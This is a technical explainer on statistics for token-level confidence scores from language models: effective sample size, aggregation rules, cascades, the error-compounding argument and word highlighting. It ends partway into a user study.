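The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the correlated scores do. For the average of *n* independent scores with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/*n*. Correlation adds a term for every pair of scores. If scores *k* tokens apart have correlation ρₖ, then in a long text

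$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge 1}\rho_k\right)$$

Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further token. The sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which approaches 1, so the bracket equals 3. The variance is three times as large as it would be with independent scores, and 300 scores carry about as much information about their average as 100 independent ones. In general, if the correlation falls geometrically from a value ρ between neighbours,

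$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With a correlation ρ of 0.8, 200 scores estimate the average about as precisely as 22 independent scores would. A negative correlation has the opposite effect, because scores that alternate above and below their average estimate it more precisely than independent ones.

The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied scores for successive turns of conversations between people and language models. When testing whether a score is related to a label, such as whether a turn is manipulative, the effective size depends on how persistent both are. In one example, the correlation between neighbouring turns is 0.8 for the score and 0.33 for the label, so 200 turns count as about 117 independent ones. A correlation of 0.15 between score and label would then arise by chance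 about 11% of the time, not 3.4% as an ordinary test gives.

In Schessl's 202 conversations, 65 associations passed the ordinary test, but 30 of them failed once the analysis allowed for dependence. The conversations came from only four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns. On three public collections of dialogue, almost every association still passed, so ignoring dependence does not always change the conclusions.

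Assuming that correlation falls geometrically may understate the dependence between scores in long documents. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2 to compute the negative log-probability of each token in existing documents. The correlations between these values faded so slowly with distance that their sum kept growing with the length of the text.

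The Hurst parameter measures lasting dependence between scores. It is 0.5 when there is none and was about 0.70 across the documents studied. At 0.70, halving the error of an average takes about ten times as many tokens, compared with four times as many if the scores were independent. The parameter was 0.79 for program code but 0.50 for files of separate maths questions.

This can be consistent with the rapid fading that Zhang and colleagues found. They removed slow drifts before measuring, and correlations too small to detect at any one distance can still add up over thousands of tokens. The long-range pattern may also differ in generated text because, as *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) points out, errors can compound when a model continues its own output.

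### Many tokens from a few responses

A dataset of token scores usually contains many responses, each with its own general level of confidence. A simple model for such data gives every pair of tokens in the same response the same correlation ρ, and pairs from different responses no correlation. With *m* tokens in each response,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. For 50 responses of 200 tokens with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 tokens count as about 480 independent ones.

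| Responses | Tokens per response | Total tokens | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 478 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 489 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 957 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

At this correlation, a single response can never count for more than 10 independent tokens, however long it is. Doubling the length of the responses therefore adds almost nothing to the effective sample size, while doubling their number doubles it. The same correlation reduces the effective sample size much less when groups are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), on test prompts built from shared templates, gives a design effect of only 1.9 for groups of ten.

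Variation in response length reduces the effective size further. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) shows that when lengths vary, *m* should be an average that weights each response by its length. If half of the 50 responses have 100 tokens and half have 300, *m* is 250 rather than 200, and the effective size drops from 478 to 386.

Noonan's main result is about choosing cutoffs from data, which matters for any tool that flags low scores. The relevant correlation is how strongly items from the same document tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. Noonan tested this on a program that finds names in text, using about 1,000 sentences sampled as whole documents. These were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for choosing a cutoff at the median, but 621 for one at the 95th percentile.

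The correlation between scores can be a poor measure of how strongly they move together. In a set of reading questions, Noonan found almost no correlation (−0.003) between the scores of questions about the same paragraph, but a correlation of 0.064 for whether those scores were in the top tenth.

The formula is also only an approximation. Noonan applied it to 25,028 partial solutions to 500 problems, each with an estimated chance of success, after adding a little random noise to break ties. The formula gave an effective size of 812, while repeatedly resampling whole problems gave about 1,300. One likely reason for the difference is that problems with more partial solutions tended to have lower scores, which the formula does not account for.

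### Error bars and train-test splits

Error bars that treat every token as independent will usually be too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests in which questions come in related groups. The same calculation works for tokens grouped by document. With *s* for a score, *s̄* for the overall average and *c* for a document, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

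For every pair of scores in the same document, the added term multiplies one score's difference from the overall average by the other's. If the scores in a document tend to lie on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the error bar widens.

Miller computed both versions of the standard error for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, an error three times as large means that the data are only as precise as an independent sample about a ninth the size. On RACE-H, another reading test, the error rose by only 10%.

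Resampling gives error bars for measures that have no simple formula, such as AUROC. For a dataset of 50 documents, one draws 50 documents at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure on every token in the documents drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the error bar. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), on document search, uses 10,000 repetitions and notes that resampling single queries would have overstated the effective sample size about threefold. The library *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups, such as repeated answers to one question. The error bars become unreliable when there are only a few documents.

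Developers should also group tokens by response when they divide data for training and testing, so that all the tokens of a response are in the same set. If a developer trains a detector of wrong words and assigns tokens to the two sets at random, almost every response will have tokens in both. The detector can then learn a response's topic or general level of confidence during training and use it in the test. It will have no such help with a new response, so the test will overestimate its performance.

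A random split can also make a cutoff look more reliable than it is. Noonan discusses a published method for setting cutoffs that should cover 95% of new cases. Average coverage was 95.0% when its developers pooled their calibration and test examples and split them again at random 200 times, but coverage was 90.6% on the original test set. Shared documents may not have caused this gap, but the random splits did not show it.

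Which tokens count as one document depends on what they share. If a dataset has five responses to each of ten questions, the five responses to a question should count as one document, because the question's difficulty affects all of them. The error bars are then based on ten independent documents, even if the responses contain 10,000 tokens.

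## Combining token scores into one score

A model returns a score for every token, but a program that accepts or rejects an answer needs a single number. Researchers call combining the token scores into one number "aggregation". Common aggregation rules can give very different results, even for a single word.

### From word parts to words

Suppose a model writes a rare surname as three tokens, with scores of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole name is the product, 0.294. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of that product, is 0.665, and the arithmetic mean is 0.76.

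Only the product is the probability of the name. The means are higher because they give the two easily predicted tokens as much weight as the first. With a cutoff of 0.5, only the product would flag the name. If the vocabulary contained the name as a single token with a probability of 0.294, all three rules would flag it. A mean over word parts therefore depends on how the model splits the word. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's parts first removes this effect, whatever rule then combines the word scores.

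### Five rules for a whole answer

The table applies the common rules to a 23-token answer like the one that began with "Spanish". The invented scores are 0.20 for the first token and 0.99 for each of the other 22.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean | *n*th root of the product | 0.92 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.96 |
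| Minimum | lowest of p₁, …, pₙ | 0.20 |
| Last token only | pₙ | 0.99 |

The product of the token scores is the probability of the exact text. It is also the probability that the answer is right if each score is the probability that its token is right after a correct prefix, and if a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. The first condition fails when several wordings would be right, because the model divides probability between words such as "big" and "large". The second fails when the model corrects itself or makes a mistake that doesn't matter. Both failures make the product too low as an estimate of whether the answer is right. The gap can be very large in long texts, since 500 tokens with scores of 0.99 have a product of about 0.007.

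The geometric mean is the score that would give the same product if every token had it. Its inverse, perplexity, is a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. Treating the geometric mean as the chance that an answer is right means assuming that a 500-token answer is as likely to be right as one typical token in it. In the table, the geometric mean is 0.92 because the 22 easy tokens outweigh the uncertain first one.

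The arithmetic mean hides that doubt even more. If the first score fell from 0.20 to 0.02, the geometric mean would drop from 0.92 to 0.84, but the arithmetic mean would drop only from 0.96 to 0.95. The arithmetic mean would be the expected share of correct tokens if each score were the unconditional probability that its token is correct, whether or not errors occur together. But each score is conditional on the earlier tokens, so tokens that merely follow from a mistake still score close to 1. An answer can also have a high share of correct tokens and still be wrong, if the incorrect token is the name the user asked for.

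The minimum is the score of the text's least likely token. It would equal the probability that every token is right if each score were the unconditional probability that its token is right, and if other tokens were wrong only when the least likely one was wrong too. It is misleading when the least likely token is just an unusual choice of word. It also tends to be lower for longer texts, because they have more places for an unlikely token. If each token independently has a 1% chance of scoring below 0.2, about 10% of 10-token answers contain such a token, compared with more than 99% of 500-token answers.

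Scoring only the tokens that state the final answer leaves out the reasoning and its many arbitrary choices of wording. This method depends on the reasoning being correct, so it fails when the answer repeats a wrong conclusion from that reasoning.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Sometimes a developer knows how often each part of a text is right but not whether the errors occur together. For example, separate audits might show that a system gets 95% of names right and 95% of dates right. If *m*ᵢ is the unconditional chance that part *i* is right, then

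$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i (1-m_i)\Big)\;\le\; P(\text{all right})\;\le\;\min_i m_i$$

The upper bound holds because the whole text cannot be right more often than the part least likely to be right. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate error chances, and equals that sum when no two errors occur in the same text. If the composer has a 0.8 chance of being right and the year has a 0.7 chance, the bounds are 0.50 and 0.70. Assuming independence gives 0.56, and the linked errors in the earlier table gave 0.68.

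The bounds widen quickly as the number of parts grows:

| Words, each right with chance 0.95 | Lowest chance that all are right | If errors are independent | Highest chance | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 | 1 |

The expected number of errors is the sum of the words' error chances, whether or not the errors are independent. If each word has a 5% chance of being wrong, 100 answers of twenty words each will contain 100 wrong words on average. Those 100 errors could be spread one per answer, leaving no answer entirely right, or they could fill five answers and leave the other 95 flawless. An editor who corrects single words has the same amount of work in both cases, but a business that can use only flawless answers is better off in the second.

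These bounds apply to unconditional chances, not to a model's conditional scores.

### Length bias and its correction

Every factor in the product is below 1, so longer answers get lower products. Part of this penalty is justified, because a longer answer has more places to go wrong. But a full sentence also gets a lower product than a bare name with the same meaning. Length normalisation, which usually means replacing the product with the geometric mean, removes the automatic penalty for length.

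The geometric mean can also introduce a bias in the other direction, as *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns. In the 23-token example, the first token has a probability of 0.20. Repeating the question after it raises the geometric mean to 0.92, although the repetition adds no evidence.

Whether normalisation helps depends on the task. In *TokUR* (2025), a study of uncertainty in mathematical reasoning, it lowered the AUROC of the summed log-probabilities on all three sets of problems. Ranking answers by length alone, with shorter ones treated as more reliable, was competitive with real uncertainty measures. Wrong solutions seem to have been longer on average, so the sum's length penalty helped to identify them. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that a normalised version of its own method outperformed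 all the others on image questions with responses of about 1,740 tokens, but that normalisation made little difference for short answers. The paper also notes that a normalised score is no longer the model's probability of producing the response.

Length can also distort the tests of these rules. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, examined how researchers decide which answers count as correct. Many use automatic measures such as ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. The common version favours short answers. If it marks a long correct answer as wrong, a score that penalises length looks more accurate than it is, because it ranks that answer low.

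Santilli and colleagues proved that labelling errors make the AUROC favour some uncertainty methods over others when the errors share a cause with the uncertainty score. Errors unrelated to the score only add noise. They compared eight uncertainty methods under seven measures of correctness, using four models and four datasets. Answer length, used alone as a score, did well under measures based on word overlap or text similarity but came last when another language model judged correctness. That model's judgements agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, so some published results in favour of the product of token probabilities may be due largely to the labels used.

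### Comparisons of the rules

Ma and colleagues compared scores for the whole response with scores for the final answer alone, using five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either answer-only score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the geometric mean over the whole response did in 13. Some of the differences were within the margin of error.

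The answer-only scores did badly because they were close to 1 almost regardless of whether the answer was correct. For the two Qwen3 models, their ECE matched the share of wrong answers to within 0.001 on every dataset, which is what a constant score of 1 would produce. The token probabilities in the reasoning were more informative. In one model, their running average began at the same level for right and wrong answers, then tended to rise in right ones and fall in wrong ones as many small differences, none decisive alone, added up.

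Scores averaged over the whole response were better calibrated than the answer-only scores, but they were still poorly calibrated on hard problems. Llama-3.2-3B solved 25.8% of the hardest set, and its ECE there was 0.636 with the arithmetic mean and 0.597 with the geometric mean. The geometric mean had the lower ECE on this set for all five models. It is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same token scores, so it has an advantage wherever scores are too high.

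The minimum can err in the opposite direction. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) reports that LLaMA-3-8B's average ECE over three sets of questions was 0.187 with the geometric mean, 0.211 with the arithmetic mean and 0.567 with the minimum. One unlikely token was enough to pull the score of a whole answer far below the model's accuracy.

The minimum can be useful even when its ECE is high, as results from Bouchard and colleagues show. They tested whether token scores predict that a program will work. The table gives their figures for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

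| Language | Programs that worked | ECE, geometric mean | ECE, minimum | AUROC, geometric mean | AUROC, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 91% | 0.015 | 0.824 | 0.580 | 0.762 |
| Java | 53% | 0.435 | 0.249 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| SQL | 45% | 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.529 | 0.602 |

On Python, the geometric mean of the token scores was almost perfectly calibrated, averaging around 0.9 when about nine programs in ten worked, but it barely separated working programs from broken ones. On SQL it was still high although fewer than half of the queries worked, so the good calibration on Python was largely a coincidence. The minimum token score was far too low as an estimate of how often the Python programs worked, but it ranked them much better than the geometric mean did.

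The minimum had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The geometric mean had the lower ECE in all five Python cases, and the minimum had the lower ECE in the other ten. Among the scores that need only one response, a different minimum had the highest AUROC in 12 of the 15 cases. It is taken at the position where the model's probabilities were most spread out over the leading candidates.

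Amit and colleagues also found that the best rule for calibration was not the best for ranking. For small parts of long answers, the sum of the log-probabilities had the best AUROC, and it ranks the parts exactly as the product does. The highest single token probability had the lowest ECE, narrowly ahead of several other rules. The sum may have ranked well because parts with more tokens, such as longer numbers, are harder to get right.

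### Why calibration and ranking favour different rules

For answers of equal length, the product of the token scores and their geometric mean always give the same ranking, because taking the *n*th root preserves order. Their calibration can still be very different, because it depends on the values of the scores and not only on their order.

When answers differ in length, the product and the geometric mean of their token scores can rank them differently. An answer of two tokens, each scored 0.8, has a product of 0.64 and a geometric mean of 0.80. An answer of ten tokens, each scored 0.9, has a product of 0.35 and a geometric mean of 0.90. The product ranks the short answer first, and the geometric mean ranks the long one first.

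A developer who has answers already marked right or wrong can use them to correct the level of a score. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to observed accuracy. When Ma and colleagues applied it to an answer-only score of Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest problems, the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.064. As few as 50 marked answers brought much of the benefit. But the curve cannot move a right answer above a wrong one that had a higher score, so if marked answers are available, it makes sense to choose the rule that ranks answers best and then recalibrate its scores.

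The corrected scores are only valid for similar questions and the same model. Ma and colleagues fitted a curve to one Qwen3 model on the hardest problems, and applying it to an easier set raised the model's ECE by 0.242. Recalibration can also make the scores worse at ranking answers. Amit and colleagues got their lowest ECE by sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin, but the AUROC fell. One likely reason is that all the answers in a bin then have the same score.

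### Passing a query to a larger model

A cascade saves money by letting a small model answer first and passing the query to a larger model only when the small model's confidence is low. Suppose the small model answers 70 of 100 queries correctly, and the larger model answers the same 70 correctly, plus 20 of the other 30. If the system passes on 30 queries at random, it gets 76 right on average. If it passes on the 30 that the small model got wrong, it gets 90 right. The cost is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how well the confidence scores rank the queries.

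*Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes two basic rules. Chow-Sum passes a query on when the sum of the answer's log-probabilities is too low, and Chow-Average does so when their average is too low. The sum and average are the logarithms of the product and the geometric mean, so the rules have the same weaknesses as those scores. If every token scores 0.98 and the minimum product is 0.5, Chow-Sum keeps a 34-token answer but passes the query on if the answer has 35 tokens. Chow-Average treats both answers the same, but it would keep the 23-token answer with the doubtful first word if the minimum geometric mean were anything below 0.92.

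A quantile is a compromise between an average and the minimum. The 0.4 quantile, for example, is the value that 40% of the token scores fall below. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) compared the sum, average, minimum, maximum and two quantiles on language understanding and translation, and found that the 0.4 quantile performed comparably to its default rule. A quantile still doesn't reflect a single decisive token, because about nine scores in a 23-token answer lie below the 0.4 quantile.

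A system can avoid combining token scores by choosing which model to use at each token. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) describes a method in which the larger model writes the next token whenever the small model's highest probability is below a limit. The paper recommends using the highest probability when the goal is to get individual tokens right, and entropy when the goal is to match the distribution of the text. But if the small model has already written a wrong name with a score just above the limit, and the words that follow have high scores, they will not trigger a switch to the larger model.

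No aggregated score shows whether the larger model would do better. A score may be low because the question is ambiguous and neither model can answer it, or because the answer can be worded in many ways and both models would handle it well. The limit should therefore be set by comparing the two models on the same queries.

### Does a long text have to go wrong?

The product rule with one constant score is the basis of a well-known argument against language models by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, reproduces LeCun's post. If *e* is the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers, the post argues, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

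$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a text contains no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concludes that training can reduce the error rate but not eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that do not write token by token.

In a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun said that the argument assumes independent errors and called this a strong assumption. However, the formula does not need independence as such. Let *e*ᵢ be the chance that token *i* is wrong when all the earlier tokens are right. By the chain rule, the chance of a text without any mistake is exactly

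$$P(\text{no mistake}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-e_i)$$

The probability that a text of *n* tokens contains no mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ if the conditional error rate *e* is the same at every position. This is also the probability of a correct answer if the model never recovers from a mistake.

The two-state formula for right and wrong tokens shows how much recovery matters. The table keeps the error rate after a right token at 1% and varies the chance that a right token follows a wrong one.

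| Chance of being right after a wrong token | All 100 tokens right | 100th token right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no recovery) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 (independent errors) | 0.37 | 0.99 |

LeCun's tree is the first row, where one mistake ruins everything after it. This is the only case in which (1 − *e*)ⁿ also gives the chance that the text ends correctly. The formula is therefore a fair estimate for a proof in which every step must hold, if the error rate is constant, but it can be far too low for a solution that the model checks and repairs.

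Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, likewise accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as an empirical question, especially for systems in which a verifier checks the output. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, shows mathematically how a perfect verifier that corrects the text at intervals can limit the build-up of errors. In the same theory, the build-up depends on the distance between dependent tokens. It has an upper bound when tokens depend only on nearby ones and a lower bound when they depend on distant ones.

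The argument also does not show that writing token by token makes errors inevitable. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives the standard defence that, by the chain rule, some next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution of texts, including one with only correct answers. But this defence covers only what a predictor could represent in principle and does not address the small errors of real models, which the criticism is about.

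In real models the error rate is not constant. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), a model was more confident and more accurate on the last digit of a result when the earlier digits were correct. An error rate counted over all the tokens of a text therefore overstates *e*, because it includes tokens written after a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this effect, in which every earlier error adds to the chance of a new one:

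$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

Here *q*ₜ is the overall chance of an error at step *t*, *q̄* is the chance when there are no earlier errors, and *c* is the strength of the effect. With *q̄* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.02, *q*ₜ is about 7% at step 100. The paper offers this model as an intuition, without fitting it to data. In the model, the chance of a flawless text is still (1 − *q̄*)ⁿ, because the chance of an error stays at *q̄* until the first error occurs.

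The error rate can change even when all earlier tokens are correct. Amit and colleagues had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, a task in which every letter has the same rule. They estimated that after a fully correct prefix, the chance of getting the next letter right fell from 0.92 near the start to about 0.23 in the longest answers. Most of the decline due to length came within about the first 70 letters. They did not vary the length experimentally, so these figures are less certain than their results on planted errors. On some tasks, a constant error rate measured near the start may therefore underestimate later errors.

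The main reply to LeCun is that few tokens carry a real risk of error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide a text into *k* key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and *n* − *k* others that grammar and context nearly determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Concentrating the errors does not by itself make a text safer. Take 1,000 tokens, 20 of them key tokens with an error rate of 2%, and the rest with a rate of 0.001%. The formula gives 0.66, and so does (1 − *e*)ⁿ with the average error rate of all the tokens. When error rates are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. The reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text:

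| Key tokens when the text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens | Chance correct at 1,000 | Chance correct at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grow in proportion, from 20 to 200 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Grow with the square root, from 20 to 63 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Stay at 20 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark. Their most direct evidence is a finding that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. This supports the claim that key tokens are rare, but if the share stays at 9% as texts get longer, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length and the decline is still exponential.

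## Flagging words below a threshold, and how readers respond

A single score for an answer can prompt a reader to check it, but doesn't show where a mistake is. Highlighting tools therefore keep a score for every word and colour the words that score below a cut-off. They judge each word only by its own score, so they tend to flag the start of a mistake and miss the words that follow from it.

### From token scores to coloured words

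A typical highlighter records the probability of each token, merges the parts of each word into one score, and colours the word if its score is below a cut-off. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) built such a tool for an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. It drops punctuation and formatting, averages the log-probabilities of each word's parts, converts the average back to a probability, and subtracts that from 1 to get an uncertainty score. The averaging can hide doubt about the first part of a word. Darker red means more uncertainty, and readers can point at a word to see its exact value or adjust the cut-off.

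Suppose a user asks who wrote a certain symphony, and where and when the composer was born. The right answer is Mozart, born in Salzburg in 1756. The model writes, "This cheerful symphony is by Haydn, who was born in Rohrau in 1732." The example below gives invented scores for the words that matter and flags those under a cut-off of 0.5.

| Word | Score | Flagged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | 0.15 | Yes | Harmless choice of wording |
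| Haydn | 0.40 | Yes | Wrong |
| Rohrau | 0.93 | No | Wrong |
| 1732 | 0.97 | No | Wrong |

If no other word scores below 0.5, the highlighter flags two words, one of them wrong, and misses the other two wrong words. Its precision, the share of flagged words that are wrong, is 1/2. Its recall, the share of wrong words that it flags, is 1/3.

Changing the cut-off does not fix this example. Lowering it to 0.3 removes the flag from "Haydn" but keeps the one on "cheerful", which scored low only because many adjectives would fit. Raising it to 0.95 flags "Rohrau", but would also flag many correct words in an ordinary text. The birthplace and the year score highly because they are true of Haydn.

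One flag can be enough for a careful reader. Anyone who looks up the symphony and finds that Mozart wrote it will see that the birthplace and year must change too. The flag is much less useful if the year appears three paragraphs later, or if someone copies only the year into a spreadsheet.

Snel and Oh measured how sharply the signal drops within a hallucination. In the four older open models they tested, entropy separated the first hallucinated token from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the same hallucination, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median hallucination was six to eight tokens long, depending on the model.

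Recall therefore depends heavily on whether it is counted by tokens or by hallucinations. If every hallucination were seven tokens long and a highlighter caught only the first token of each, its recall would be 14% by tokens and 100% by hallucinations. Even the first token is not a dependable signal, since Snel and Oh found that its detectability varied widely between responses.

### How often a flag is right

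Most words in a good text are correct, so even a fairly selective cut-off produces many false flags. Suppose 50 words in 1,000 are wrong. A cut-off that flags 60% of the wrong words and only 3% of the correct ones will flag 30 wrong words and about 29 correct ones.

Speech recognition provides large-scale evidence because researchers can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, did this for nine recognisers and about 387,000 words. The word scores had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. Precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64, so about half of the flags were false and about half of the errors were not flagged.

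These figures are optimistic because Kuhn and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each transcript after seeing its errors. The best cut-off averaged 0.55 for one recogniser and 0.94 for another. For Whisper, a widely used recogniser, it averaged 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across transcripts. A developer who has to fix one cut-off in advance will often choose a value far from the best one for a given transcript.

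A speech recogniser also has a recording of each word, while a language model has only the preceding text. Errors that follow from earlier errors may therefore be harder to catch in generated text than in transcripts.

### Why flags cluster

Suppose a highlighter flags 2% of all words and each text has 300 words. The average is six flags per text, whether or not the flags depend on one another. If the flags were independent, the share of texts with no flags would be

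$$0.98^{300} \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2%. Almost every text would need a reader's attention.

Real texts differ in difficulty, and low scores tend to occur together. Suppose that 90% of texts are easy, with 0.5% of their words flagged, and 10% are hard, with 15.5% flagged. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5% = 2%, but most of the flags are in the hard texts.

| | Independent flags | Clustered flags |
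|---|---|---|
| Average flags per text | 6 | 6 |
| Texts with no flags | 0.2% | 20% |
| Texts with 1 to 15 flags | 99.7% | 70% |
| Texts with more than 15 flags | Under 0.1% | 10% |

A typical hard text has about 46 flags. A developer who knows only that 2% of words are flagged cannot predict how many texts a rule will send to a reviewer. If the rule sends every text with at least one flag, the reviewer gets 998 of 1,000 texts when flags are independent and 800 when they are clustered. If it sends only texts with more than 15 flags, the reviewer gets almost none when flags are independent and 100 when they are clustered.

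The clustering can be informative. For all nine recognisers, Kuhn and colleagues found that transcripts with lower average confidence had more errors, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.88 in magnitude. A text with many flags therefore probably has more errors than one with few. Flagging the lowest-scoring 2% of words in each text would remove the clusters but lose this information, because a text with no errors would have the same proportion of its words flagged as a text with many.

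A cluster of errors may produce only one flag. The only flag in a text may mark an unusual adjective, or it may mark a wrong name followed by twenty wrong details that are not flagged.

### Guarantees for dependent tokens

A developer may want a cut-off that comes with a guarantee, for example that it will flag at least 90% of wrong words. A standard statistical method for this is conformal prediction. The developer collects *n* words known to be wrong, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the *k*th score as the cut-off, where

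$$k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 wrong words, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score, and the highlighter flags every word that scores at or below it. The score of a new wrong word can fall in any of 100 places in the order. If all the places are equally likely, the highlighter flags the word with probability 90/100.

The places are equally likely if the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the scores of neighbouring tokens generally are not, because a low score at the start of a mistake followed by high ones is much more common than the same scores in reverse order.

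Words from the same text also share a general level of confidence. Suppose the 99 wrong words come from only three texts, 33 from each, and all the wrong words in a text have the same score. The cut-off, which is the 90th lowest score, is the score of the wrong words in the highest-scoring text. A fourth text is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so its wrong words score above the cut-off a quarter of the time. On average the cut-off flags 75% of wrong words instead of 90%, and in any one text it flags all of the wrong words or none.

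A threshold that is guaranteed to flag 90% of the wrong words can still be useless. Suppose mistakes come in runs of seven words, in which the first word always scores low and the other six score like correct words. To flag 90% of the wrong words, the threshold must flag every first word and about 88% of the later ones, so it will also flag about 88% of the correct words.

Calibrating on whole texts deals with dependence inside a text by reducing each text to one number. For each text in the calibration set, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that would flag all its wrong words, which is the score of its highest-scoring wrong word. A text without errors counts as zero. The developer then applies the same rule to these numbers instead of to the word scores. If a new text is exchangeable with the calibration texts, the resulting cut-off has at least a 90% chance of flagging all its wrong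 words, however the words within it depend on one another.

This requires at least nine marked texts for a 90% guarantee and 19 for a 95% one. With fewer texts, the developer can be sure of meeting the target only by flagging every word. The guarantee also does not limit false flags. The Haydn sentence would contribute a value of 0.97, and a cut-off near that level would flag much of any text. If the developer requires only one flag in each chain of linked errors, the same sentence contributes 0.40. This weaker requirement may be good enough for readers who understand that one mistake can lead to others.

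Another approach keeps the word scores but gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, such as words that appeared in a similar context. If *sᵢ* is the score of past wrong word *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, the cut-off is the smallest value *c* for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i\le c} w_i \;\ge\; 0.9\left(1+\sum_i w_i\right)$$

The 1 on the right is the new word's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. The hope is that words in similar situations are close to exchangeable, even if all words together are not.

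Weighting past words unequally reduces the information they provide. If 50 past words have a weight of 1 and 400 have a weight of 0.1, the 450 words provide about as much information as 150 equally weighted ones. Coverage can also fall below 90% if the similar cases differ from the new one in ways that affect the score. The usual limit on this shortfall assumes the weights are fixed in advance, but weights based on similarity change with each new text.

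Some tools learn from past texts but do not guarantee that they will catch a given share of the errors in a new response. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict from token-level signals whether a word, sentence or passage is supported by evidence. They had 7,059 such items from 150 responses, and kept 30 whole responses for testing. Splitting the data by response makes the test fairer, but it does not provide that guarantee.

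### Programmers and flawed code

The best-known test of highlighting with human users is the main experiment of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each worked on three short Python tasks for up to ten minutes each, starting each task from a flawed solution by Codex, an early code-writing model. One solution had no highlights, one had low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to edit.

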